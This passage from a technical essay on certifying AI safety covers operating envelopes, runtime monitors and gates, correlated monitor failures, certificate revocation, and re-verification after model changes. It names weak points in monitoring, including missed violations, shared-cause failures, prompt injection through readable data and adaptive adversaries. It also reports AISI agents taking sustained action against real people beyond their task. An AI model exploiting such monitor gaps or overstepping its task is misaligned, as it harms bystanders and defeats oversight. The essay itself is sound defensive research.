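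Federal regulators cited 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled thousands of cars in June for a software fix, and resumed the rides later in the year.

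Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued its service on city streets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

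A freeway was an approved type of road, and a digital map would have placed each car inside its domain. On Route 101, however, the road had been closed, and unless someone updated its map, the car could detect the closure only from cones, signs and vehicles at the scene. If a closed lane belongs to the domain, the guarantee covers it and each entry is a failure; if it does not, the cars left their envelope without reacting as the rules require. Waymo's low overall crash rate does not settle the matter, because it is an average over all driving.

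The DMV's new boundary excluded all freeways, although the problem was with closed lanes. A car can stay within that boundary because it can identify a freeway from a map, whereas excluding only closed lanes would have relied on the same perception that had just failed. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to Waymo. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection, where the car had obeyed an officer directing traffic but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Listing "intersections with manual traffic control" as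 a condition would have been accurate, but it would not have warned anyone about the risk of such an obstruction.

### An envelope for a language-model agent

Lee and colleagues point out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering depend on well-specified system boundaries. A language model's behaviour varies with its prompt, and its risks change with the software and setting around it. Its operating envelope therefore has to specify conditions that have no equivalent in driving.

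The envelope must first specify the users, since some people will try to make a publicly available tool fail. It must list tools and permissions separately, because an agent that can edit a record is far more dangerous with an administrator's login than with a clerk's. It must also specify network access, which determines how far a mistake can spread, and data sources, because a language model may treat text it reads as an instruction. An outsider who can write into a customer's notes may therefore be able to steer the agent.

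Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If an episode has 20 tool calls and each carries an equal, independent risk of failure, the risk per call must be no more than about one in 200,000 to keep the risk for the whole episode within one in 10,000. Tests on tasks with three calls would be weak evidence about tasks with 20.

For the office agent, a full envelope might look like this:

| Attribute | Inside the envelope | How the firm knows |
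|---|---|---|
| Users | The 40 sales and support staff, signed in to their own accounts | The login server refuses everyone else |
| Requests | Typed in English, at most 2,000 characters, no attachments | Software checks length and attachments; a language detector estimates the rest |
| Tools | Look up a customer, edit a field, ask the user a question | The interface offers no others |
| Permissions | Read and edit the customer table, at most five records per episode, no deletions | The database rejects anything else |
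| Network access | The customer database and the vendor's model server | A firewall blocks other addresses |
| Data sources | The request and the customer table, except its free-text notes | The database hides the notes |
| Length of task | At most 20 tool calls and five minutes | A counter and a clock end the episode |
| Mix of work | Archive records in at most 5 per cent of each week's episodes | Software counts archive episodes and refuses any beyond the cap |
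| Intent | No user is trying to make the agent fail | The firm assumes it |

With archive work capped at 5 per cent, the failure rates used earlier give about one failure in 17,000 episodes. The firm can trust some rows more than others. A database permission holds whatever the model does, while a language detector will sometimes let a Dutch request through. Nobody checks the last row, so the guarantee does not cover hostile staff.

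The firewall row, which looks like one of the safest, depends on somebody configuring the firewall correctly. For example, a developer might test a model's hacking skills on a practice network and tell the model it is in a simulation, when a configuration mistake has left the test machine connected to the internet.

The envelope for this imagined test specifies that the model has no access to real systems, but this is false from the start. Any safety claim that relies on isolation therefore does not apply to the run, however sound its reasoning. Telling the model that its surroundings are simulated does not isolate it, and if the statement is wrong, it may make the model less careful. A tester can check isolation directly by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run, and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

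### Can anyone model an open world?

Most rows in the sample envelope concern things the firm controls. But a car shares the road with strangers, so a proof about what happens on it also needs a world model that covers everything relevant around the car. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a good enough model for an open world, where things may turn up that no designer anticipated.

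Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, bases his objection on the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation among familiar cases, and he considers measuring it a solved problem. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the system's knowledge, such as how people will ride a new kind of scooter. To detect something new, the system must represent unfamiliar things differently from familiar ones, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee this. For example, a network that represents closed and open lanes in the same way cannot flag a closed one. He concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proved, and suggests the name "provable safety modulo assumptions". Researchers could then measure progress by how far they shrink the assumptions.

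Advocates of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees will not overheat. Where the designers are unsure, they can include every plausible possibility and prove safety for all of them, which in effect makes the envelope a family of distributions.

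Other critics doubt that a model this cautious would leave the system able to do anything useful. Driving illustrates the problem. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, comes with a proof that a car obeying them will not cause a crash, given assumptions about its sensors and brakes and about how other road users reasonably behave. If we drop the assumption about pedestrians, one may step out from behind any parked van. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time ρ and braking b, needs a distance of vρ + v²/(2b) to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car that must be able to stop within 5 metres can go no faster than about 19 kilometres an hour. If the pedestrian may appear 1 metre ahead, the limit is below 6 kilometres an hour, roughly walking pace. The proof would then cover pedestrians who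 behave unreasonably, but few people would want a car that slow.

The advocates would supplement the model with a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a backup controller when the two disagree. They would also make the guarantee expire after a short time, so that the system has to pass verification again before it continues. I think the advocates are right, against some critics, that a system with a real guarantee can still need a monitor, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and the monitor checks that condition. But Dietterich's objection also applies to the monitor, which can react only to differences that appear in its data.

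Advocates and critics disagree less about language than their argument suggests. Advocates accept that natural language is too open for a formal safety specification, and propose their method for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Those areas exclude much of the work that companies want from language models. Advocates also point out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions, and that they at least write theirs down. This makes the assumptions easier to check but doesn't remove the need to check them.

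One theorem shows how much can depend on a single assumption about the world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors consider a system that keeps many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as observations arrive. A guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm is above a threshold under the most cautious theory that is still plausible, as the commentary *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* explains.

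Let π be the probability that the system initially assigns to the true theory, and choose a small number δ. Ville's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δπ, however long the system runs. If π is one in 1,000 and δ is 0.05, this floor is one in 20,000. No more than 20,000 theories can be at or above the floor at once, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. The true theory is among them, so the highest probability of harm that any of them gives is an upper bound on the real probability.

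If the true theory is not among those considered, π is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The commentary notes that the theorem gives no weaker guarantee for a system whose best theory is nearly right, and argues that checking whether the true theory is included amounts to solving the original safety problem. This overstates the difficulty a little, because it is easier to include the right theory among thousands than to know which one it is. But if every theory in the system treats a mapped freeway as open, the guardrail will accept driving into a closed lane, however many miles of data the system has collected.

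## The monitoring regime: what is watched and what follows an alarm

An operating envelope protects nobody unless something detects that the system has left it and a response follows. The monitoring regime, M, has three jobs: detecting that the system has left its envelope, stopping a forbidden action before it takes effect, and collecting evidence that may justify withdrawing the certificate. For each job, the regime has to specify a signal, a rule for deciding when the signal counts as an alarm, a time limit and a fallback. For the office agent, it might look like this:

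| Job | Signal | Decision rule | Time allowed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an exit from the envelope | Output of the language detector | Refuse the request if the detector rates English below 95 per cent | Before the agent receives the request | A member of staff handles the request |
| Stop a forbidden edit | The proposed edit, the request and the edits already made | Block the edit if its mismatch score reaches a set threshold | Before the database saves the edit | Undo unfinished edits and switch to read-only mode |
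| Collect evidence against the certificate | Failures that staff find when they audit episodes | Withdraw the certificate when a running test reaches its limit | One working day after staff confirm a failure | Staff make all edits by hand until recertification |

A monitor built for one of these jobs may be useless for another. The check on edits will not flag a request in Dutch if the resulting edit looks normal, and the language detector will not flag an English request that leads to a wrong edit.

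An alarm also has to lead to a response. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitoring can prevent harm when detection triggers automated safeguards or human review. If the response is human review, the agent has to wait for it. Otherwise, an alert sent at 6 p.m. and read at 9 the next morning would not stop an edit the agent made at 6:01 p.m.

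The office can wait because the database can hold an edit until the check is finished. Traffic keeps moving while a car's monitor runs its check, so the car's designers have to account for the monitor's delay in the safety argument.

### A trusted fallback behind an untrusted controller

The usual way to do this is runtime assurance, and its basic design is the simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes it for driverless cars. An advanced controller, which can be a black box, does most of the driving, and a simpler baseline controller serves as the fallback. A decision module repeatedly measures the situation and checks a switching condition. It passes on the advanced controller's command if the condition holds and switches to the fallback if the condition is about to fail. The advanced controller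 regains control once the condition holds with some margin.

Take a car following another in the same lane. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving rules described earlier, supplies the switching condition: the gap must be larger than

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

(or larger than zero, if d is negative). Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its comfortable braking rate, and B is the front car's hardest braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time at maximum acceleration. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car needs for an emergency stop.

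Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The fallback must then take over before the gap shrinks to about 40 metres. If the monitor and brakes take one second to respond, it must take over before the gap shrinks to 56.5 metres. A slow monitor can still support a valid proof, but it has to interrupt the advanced controller much earlier.

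Engineers mainly need to prove that the fallback avoids a collision from every state in which the switching condition holds. The decision module must measure the gap and the speeds accurately and often enough, and hand over control while the condition still holds. Engineers also need evidence about the physical world, for instance that wet brakes still deliver the rate b. They don't need to prove anything about how the advanced controller chooses its commands, because the formula already covers the worst it could do before the fallback takes over. But every command must pass through the decision module, and the car must be physically unable to accelerate faster than a.

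Some fallbacks need stronger assumptions than others, so Eberhart and colleagues back up one fallback with another that assumes less. In their example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place on the roadside. They prove that the preferred fallback gets it there safely if the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of those cars changes speed, a second fallback abandons the stopping place and only avoids a collision. They prove that this fallback is safe under a weaker assumption.

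Read-only mode is not always a safe fallback for the office agent, because stopping halfway through a two-step edit can leave a record wrong. The firm can avoid this by grouping both steps into one transaction, so that the database saves either both or neither. The agent cannot take back an email it has already sent, so the monitor must catch that kind of action beforehand.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

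A gate is a monitor that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce on an agent whose actions are irreversible. The gate must be sound, meaning the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning it never blocks or changes anything if the agent's whole sequence of proposals complies with the rule.

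Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation is complete at some definite step and no later action can repair it. The gate must also be able to recognise that step from the record so far and the proposed action. When both conditions hold, the gate can enforce the rule by refusing exactly the action that would complete a violation. For example, a gate needs only a running total to enforce the rule "Never pay one recipient more than £1,000 in a day".

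A gate that can only allow or refuse actions cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate blocks the agent's first payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the money has gone. Choosing at random does not help. A system that could hold payments until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. With only a gate, the firm would do better to require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property.

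A rulebook can also fail by forbidding nothing, much as one of Moon and Varshney's verified properties held only because it had nothing to apply to. Ray proves that no program can always tell whether a rulebook has this flaw if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down. A program can do so if counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed limits. Such rules can still express spending caps, quotas and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access.

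These results assume that the gate has access to the relevant facts. It can read the total paid today from a ledger, but to enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", it needs a way to determine whether a piece of text contains personal data. In practice, a language model often does this by scoring the proposed action. The model will sometimes be wrong, so the guarantee depends on its error rate.

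### From one missed step to an unsafe episode

Suppose an episode has at most H steps and that, whenever the agent proposes a violation, the gate lets it through with probability at most δ/H. Write Lₜ for the event that the agent proposes a violation at step t and the gate allows it. Then

Pr[unsafe episode] ≤ Pr[L₁] + Pr[L₂] + … + Pr[L_H] ≤ H × δ/H = δ.

The first inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The second holds because Pr[Lₜ] is the probability that the agent proposes a violation at step t times the probability that the gate misses it, and the first factor is at most 1. The steps need not be independent. The bound holds even if the agent attempts a violation at every step, provided its violations resemble the ones used to measure the gate.

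With H = 50 and δ = 0.001, the gate may miss at most 0.00002 of violations, or one in 50,000.

Showing that a gate is this good takes a lot of data. In Ray's method, the judge gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects n example violations and has the judge score them. Suppose the threshold is the lowest of these scores. A new violation then gets through only if it scores lower than all n examples. If it comes from the same source as the examples, it is no more likely than any of them to have the lowest of the n + 1 scores, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/(n + 1). Reducing this to 0.00002 takes 49,999 examples. With any fewer, the method can meet the target only by blocking every action, which makes the agent useless.

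For the office agent, the limit is the one in 200,000 per tool call worked out earlier, even if missed violations could use up the whole of ε. Meeting it takes 199,999 examples of wrong edits. Few offices have seen that many, so the vendor would have to write or generate most of them, and invented violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

The result is also an average over all the samples the developer might have collected. With exactly 49,999 examples, there is about a 37 per cent chance that this particular gate misses more than one violation in 50,000.

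Calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor H. For δ = 0.001, Ray's argument then needs only 999 episodes, but they must resemble future episodes in every relevant respect, including how often the agent attempts a violation, so the evidence applies to only one model. The per-step method only requires the violations used for calibration to resemble future ones.

Ray's experiments show how far current data falls short of such targets. He used 23 different judges to score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. Only 35 were violations. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge's gate blocked everything, because half of the violations were too few to calibrate on. At a target of 10 per cent, the gate using Google's small Gemma-2-9B model missed about 1 per cent of violations and blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

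In another experiment, Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate. One gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also intervened on 78 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. This supports the earlier warning that more monitoring doesn't automatically make a guarantee stronger.

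A miss rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor either. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### A certificate that covers any controller

A gate does not need examples of violations if software can recognise danger from a few plain facts. Baheri and Wei (2026) build a certificate on this idea in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They replace the agent's history, which can grow without limit, with a short list of yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer. In their file-system test, the facts include whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has permission to write, and whether a user has confirmed the change. Four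 such facts give at most 16 states, some of which count as unsafe.

Ordinary logs show how often each action led from one state to another. Because the logs are finite, the method does not trust these frequencies exactly. It draws a margin around them and considers every set of probabilities within the margin. It then works backwards from the end of the task. Let V₀(s) be 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For k remaining steps,

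Vₖ(s) = the largest value of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and "largest" covers every permitted action and every plausible set of probabilities q for that action. (Unsafe states keep the value 1, and a halted agent has the value 0.) Vₖ(s) is then an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. If the value at the start exceeds the tolerated probability, the method forbids actions in particular states until it no longer does.

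Since the calculation assumes the worst permitted action at every step, the limit holds for every controller behind the filter, including one whose actions depend on its whole history or are random. A firm can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. The certified class therefore includes every model, as it does in Moon and Varshney's containment proof.

The certificate rests on six assumptions:

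- Once the current state and action are known, earlier history makes no difference to the probabilities of the next state.
- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- The agent can halt from any other state, and halting is safe.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it.
- The engineers have listed every state that each action can lead to, though they need not know the probabilities.
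- They decided how many log entries to use for each state and action before looking at the logs.

The last assumption is needed because the logged agent reacted to earlier results, so the number of entries depends on their contents. If an action has too few entries, the method assumes that each listed outcome could have any probability. The guarantee still holds, but the limit is looser.

Baheri and Wei tested one filter on a scripted agent and on three small open-weight language models, each at two settings. They built the filter from logs of the scripted agent, which contained no dangerous sequences. Without the filter, these seven controllers ended between 0 and 84.7 per cent of their episodes in an unsafe state. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended that way, although some included instructions planted by an attacker. The filter raised one model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per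 cent, because a blocked call sent the model back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, at one of its settings, never finished a task because it kept proposing a forbidden call until the filter halted it.

A rival method treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities. It therefore assigned zero probability to dangers absent from the logs and certified zero risk, but a hostile controller then caused harm every time.

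The margin of error in estimates from the logs makes a very small failure probability hard to guarantee. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, in a system with 100 uncertain combinations of state and action. After 10,000 harmless observations, at 95 per cent confidence, the calculation must still allow about a 2 per cent chance of harm from that single action. Reducing this to 0.002 per cent would take about ten billion observations. The practical way to reach a small number is to forbid every action whose listed outcomes include harm, or a path that leads to it. The guarantee then depends almost entirely on the list. If a database has a hidden setting that deletes linked records whenever someone edits a customer's name, and the list omits that outcome, the certificate is wrong.

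The assumption about history is just as important, and logs can contradict it but cannot prove it. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation from their state, a statistical test found the defect in four of the seven cases it could check. The guarantee can tolerate small departures from the assumption, but this can raise the limit substantially. If history can shift the outcome probabilities by at most η, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, the limit rises by as much as Tη/2 over T steps. For ten steps and η = 0.01, the rise is up to five percentage points.

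For the office agent, this method could handle permissions, confirmations and the number of records edited, but it would not determine which of three customers called Smith a request refers to. "The edit matches the request" could be one of the yes-or-no facts, but only if something interprets the request correctly, which again requires the fallible judge and its 199,999 examples.

### Why stacked monitors disappoint

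Combining several mediocre monitors could reduce the number of examples needed, provided their misses are independent. Suppose a violation takes effect only if three filters all miss it, and each misses 1 per cent of violations. With independent misses, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. A few hundred examples would be enough to estimate each filter's miss rate roughly, and multiplying those estimates would give the combined miss rate.

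The multiplication fails if the filters have a weakness in common. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, models this as a shared cause that occurs with probability γ and may disable every filter at once. Otherwise, the filters fail independently. The chance that all of them miss is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the individual miss rates).

With γ = 0.001, this gives 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or almost exactly one in a thousand, which is about a thousand times the figure for independent filters. A fourth filter of the same quality would lower the bound by less than 0.1%, because no number of extra filters can bring it below γ.

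Shared causes of misses are easy to find. Three filters might run on the same base model, learn from the same training data, follow the same written definition of personal data, or depend on the same server. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of violations, even a correlation of 0.1 between their misses means that both miss about one violation in 920, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. If nothing is known about how the misses are related, the only safe figure for the whole stack is the miss rate of its best filter.

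Extra filters also cause more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless actions, together they may block up to 15 per cent.

To meet the target of 0.00002 per step, the firm would have to show that γ is no larger than that, which again takes tens of thousands of examples unless the firm has some other reason to rule out a shared failure. A second layer is more useful if it is a different kind of mechanism from the first. For example, a database permission that forbids deletions doesn't share training data or a base model with a language model that reads requests. The two can still fail from a common cause, such as an administrator who misconfigures both.

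### Evidence that withdraws the certificate

Monitoring has to continue after certification, partly because a certificate does not hold against an adversary who adapts afterwards, as Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. The gate's log is poor evidence because it records any violation the gate missed as a permitted edit. Staff therefore need to audit a random sample of finished episodes.

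Auditors also need a rule for deciding when they have found too many failures. One suitable rule is a sequential likelihood-ratio test, which compares two failure rates as results come in. Suppose the certified rate is one failure in 10,000 episodes and the worrying rate is one in 1,000. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely at the worrying rate, and each clean episode multiplies it by about 0.9991. The authority withdraws the certificate if the score reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, an agent whose failure rate is within the certified limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of losing its certificate this way, however long the audit goes on.

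Two failures among the first 1,700 audited episodes are enough to reach 20. If staff audit all 200 episodes a day, auditing 1,700 takes less than nine days. If they audit one in ten, it takes 85 days, and they miss about nine in ten of the failures that occur in that time.

After a long clean record, the test is slower to react to new failures. After 10,000 clean episodes, the score has fallen to about 1/8,000, and it would take six failures in quick succession to raise it to 20. The firm could start a new test each month, but each one would carry its own 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Singh uses a test with several alternative rates at once and makes every revocation permanent. Against a hostile controller, this reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, partly because the agent carried out fewer tasks.

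Warning signs are worth monitoring as well as failures. In Eslamimehr's design, each release has a signed manifest with an expiry date, which covers the model, its instructions, its tools and the results of its safety tests. Changes in a detector's behaviour, unusual tool use and an expired manifest count as warnings. After a breach, the controlling software must restrict the system, isolate it or return it to an approved version within a fixed number of steps. The software cannot approve a release or change its own thresholds, and bringing the system back requires a new manifest. Eslamimehr checked the logic of this life cycle on a small formal model but did not build the signing and rollback services.

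Some evidence calls for action regardless of how many failures have been counted. If an audit finds that the firewall was open, one of the guarantee's conditions was false, and the firm should suspend the agent even if it has never damaged a record. AISI took a similar approach to its own testing. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after that one incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluation activity, after tightening control of internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

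## Permitted transformations: changes that keep the guarantee valid

People usually change AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as to cut costs, add a feature or fix a security flaw. Evidence gathered before a change describes the old system, so the permitted transformations, T, must specify the changes after which people may still rely on that evidence. This section covers only changes made by people; systems that modify themselves raise further problems.

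### Five kinds of change and the closure condition

| Change | Example at the office | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) | The vendor trains the agent on past requests | The certified class, C, because the weights change |
| Compression | The vendor stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | C, for the same reason |
| New prompt | The firm adds "keep answers short" to the standard instructions | C, because the manifest includes the instructions |
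| New tool | The agent gains the ability to send email | C and the operating envelope, E |
| Software update | A new database version groups edits differently | E, and the monitoring regime, M, if the fallback relies on that grouping |

A change τ is permitted if it turns every member of the certified class into another member:

for all c ∈ C:  τ(c) ∈ C

The certified class C is closed under permitted changes, meaning that each change turns a system in C into another system in C. Any sequence of these changes therefore also ends in C, as with Melo and colleagues' approved operations, so a system that has undergone fifty permitted changes has the same limit ε on its failure probability as the original.

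The condition must hold for every member of C. Suppose C contains the full-size office agent and its compressed version, each identified by a hash. Compressing the full-size model produces the second member, but compressing the compressed version produces a third file that is not in C, so "compress the model" fails the condition. "Install the compressed version listed on the certificate" satisfies it, because the result is always the second member.

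Fixing a typo in the instructions also changes the hash. To permit such fixes, a vendor needs a wider class, such as all packages that differ from a tested one only in the spelling of their instructions. The vendor also needs evidence that the guarantee holds for every package in that class.

A change that keeps the system in C can still invalidate the guarantee if it also affects the envelope or the monitor. If an agent gains the ability to send email, it has permissions outside the old envelope, so the old evidence doesn't cover it. Removing a tool can also add risk, because an agent that can no longer ask the user a question may guess which customer called Smith a request refers to. In robotics, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether a chain of capabilities still works after an upgrade to one of them, because the upgrade may leave the robot acting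 on assumptions that are no longer true.

A vendor can justify a change by proving that behaviour stays the same, transferring an earlier proof to the altered system, passing a test protocol fixed in advance, or recertifying the system in full.

### Proving that behaviour stays the same

Compression is the natural candidate for such a proof because it is meant to reduce the memory and computation a network needs without changing what the network does. The two main methods are quantization, which stores numbers less precisely, and pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives two definitions of similar behaviour. Let f be the original network, f′ the compressed one and d the largest acceptable difference between their outputs. The strict definition requires |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ d for every input x in a given region, while the looser one requires this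 for at least a share γ of the region.

The looser definition distinguishes a compressed network that deviates on 0.5 per cent of inputs from one that deviates on 10 per cent, although both fail the strict test. It also shows how much of the tolerated failure probability a change uses up. If differences of up to d never turn a correct output into a failure, the compressed network's failure rate is at most the original's plus 1 − γ. If an agent fails once in 20,000 episodes and the tolerated rate is one in 10,000, γ must be at least 99.995 per cent.

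That calculation works only if the share weights each input by how often it occurs in use. Li, Song and Li's general definition measures the share by volume, which in effect treats all inputs as equally likely. If archive requests fill 0.001 per cent of the volume but make up 5 per cent of the work, the compressed version could get every one of them wrong and still pass.

SimCert tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer, using zeros in place of pruned neurons, and calculates a lower limit on the share of inputs for which the difference stays within d. In one of the paper's examples, the input x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and d = 0.5. The older statistical method guarantees agreement on 13.9 per cent of inputs and SimCert on 23.6 per cent, while solving the inequalities directly gives at least 77.8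 per cent. More similar networks get higher figures, but general-purpose bounds this loose will often reject a compressed network that is good enough.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, also compare a pruned network with its original. They use the network's confidence to define equivalence, which lets them cover large parts of the input space instead of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs.

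Small differences can add up over several changes. If each new version differs from the previous one by at most d, the tenth may differ from the original by up to 10d. Under the looser definition, ten changes that each preserve behaviour on 99 per cent of inputs may together preserve it on only 90 per cent. The vendor therefore has to compare every version with the originally certified one, not just with the previous one.

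Proving that a modified model behaves the same as the original rarely suits fine-tuning, because vendors fine-tune a model to change its behaviour. A model proved to behave the same would also make the original's mistakes.

### Transferring an earlier proof

Proof transfer requires only that the altered network still satisfy the certified property. If the ranges calculated by the verifier described earlier are too wide to show whether it does, a more thorough verifier splits the problem into cases, usually by whether a particular neuron is on or off, and keeps splitting until it has settled every case. The record of these splits is a tree that may have hundreds of branches.

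Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reused a different part of the proof. Their tool, FANC, finds a template, which is a set of values at a middle layer from which the rest of the network always reaches the right answer. It then adjusts the template to fit the altered network. If all the values that reach the middle layer fall inside the template, the verifier can stop there. This made verification up to 4.1 times as fast for quantized networks (median 1.55) and up to 2.8 times as fast for pruned ones (median 1.48).

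A year later, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reused the tree. Its tool, IVAN, removes the splits that helped little the first time and starts verifying the altered network from the remaining cases. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

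IVAN checks every remaining case on the new network, so an unsuitable tree slows verification but cannot produce a false proof. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 10 per cent, a larger change than ordinary compression makes, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of five networks.

They also prove a result that directly describes a set of permitted changes. Suppose a developer alters only the last layer, the old proof leaves a margin m before the property would fail, and η is the largest possible length of the vector of signals entering that layer. A fixed vector c combines the outputs into the score that the property concerns. The old tree still settles the property if the size of the weight change is at most

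m / (‖c‖ × η).

Changing the weights by δ moves the score by at most ‖c‖ × δ × η, so the guarantee still holds if this product is smaller than the margin m. With m = 2, ‖c‖ = 1.41 and η = 50, the weights may move by about 0.028, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As with behaviour, the developer must measure this distance from the certified weights.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a method that satisfies the closure condition exactly. It replaces each weight with an interval and verifies all the networks within the intervals at once. A developer may then change the weights as often as necessary within those intervals. For example, the neuron used earlier computes 2a − b and produces a value between 0.5 and 1.1. If the weight on a varies from 1.9 to 2.1, and the 1 in front of b varies from 0.9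 to 1.1, the value lies between 0.43 and 1.17. Wider intervals permit more changes but give less precise bounds, and eventually the verifier can no longer prove the property.

Later research has brought modest gains. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that parts of the original proof carry over better to quantized networks than to pruned ones, because pruning can change which neurons are active. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested Olive, a successor to IVAN, on 1,445 problems. Olive first checks the cases most likely to contain a violation. It outperforms IVAN when a violation exists and roughly matches it when the property holds. It can therefore reject a bad update sooner, but it does little to speed up renewing a valid certificate.

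Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain why templates often disappoint. They studied templates shared between questions about the same network, but the costs are similar. For a network with L layers and a template at layer k, the speed-up is roughly

1 / (1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L),

where ρ is the share of questions that the template settles, and the overhead is the cost of making and checking templates as a fraction of a full run. With seven layers, a template at the third and an overhead of 10 per cent, verification is 1.23 times as fast if half the questions match. If only a tenth match, it is slower than having no template. A template that covers many different patterns of active neurons matches more questions, but it is often too vague to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool decides where to use templates and when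 to do without them, which made it 1.13 times as fast on average as the earlier method.

Narrowing the envelope is much easier to justify than altering the weights. If no input in a large region produces a certain pattern of active neurons, no input in a smaller region inside it does either, though a network with different weights might still produce that pattern. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse facts from one verification query in a stricter query about the same network, and report speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

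The largest network Ugare and colleagues tested has 9,508 neurons, and the properties include whether slightly altered images keep their labels. The office agent has billions of weights and no formal definition of a correct edit for every request, so neither kind of proof covers a change to its model.

### Small changes with large effects

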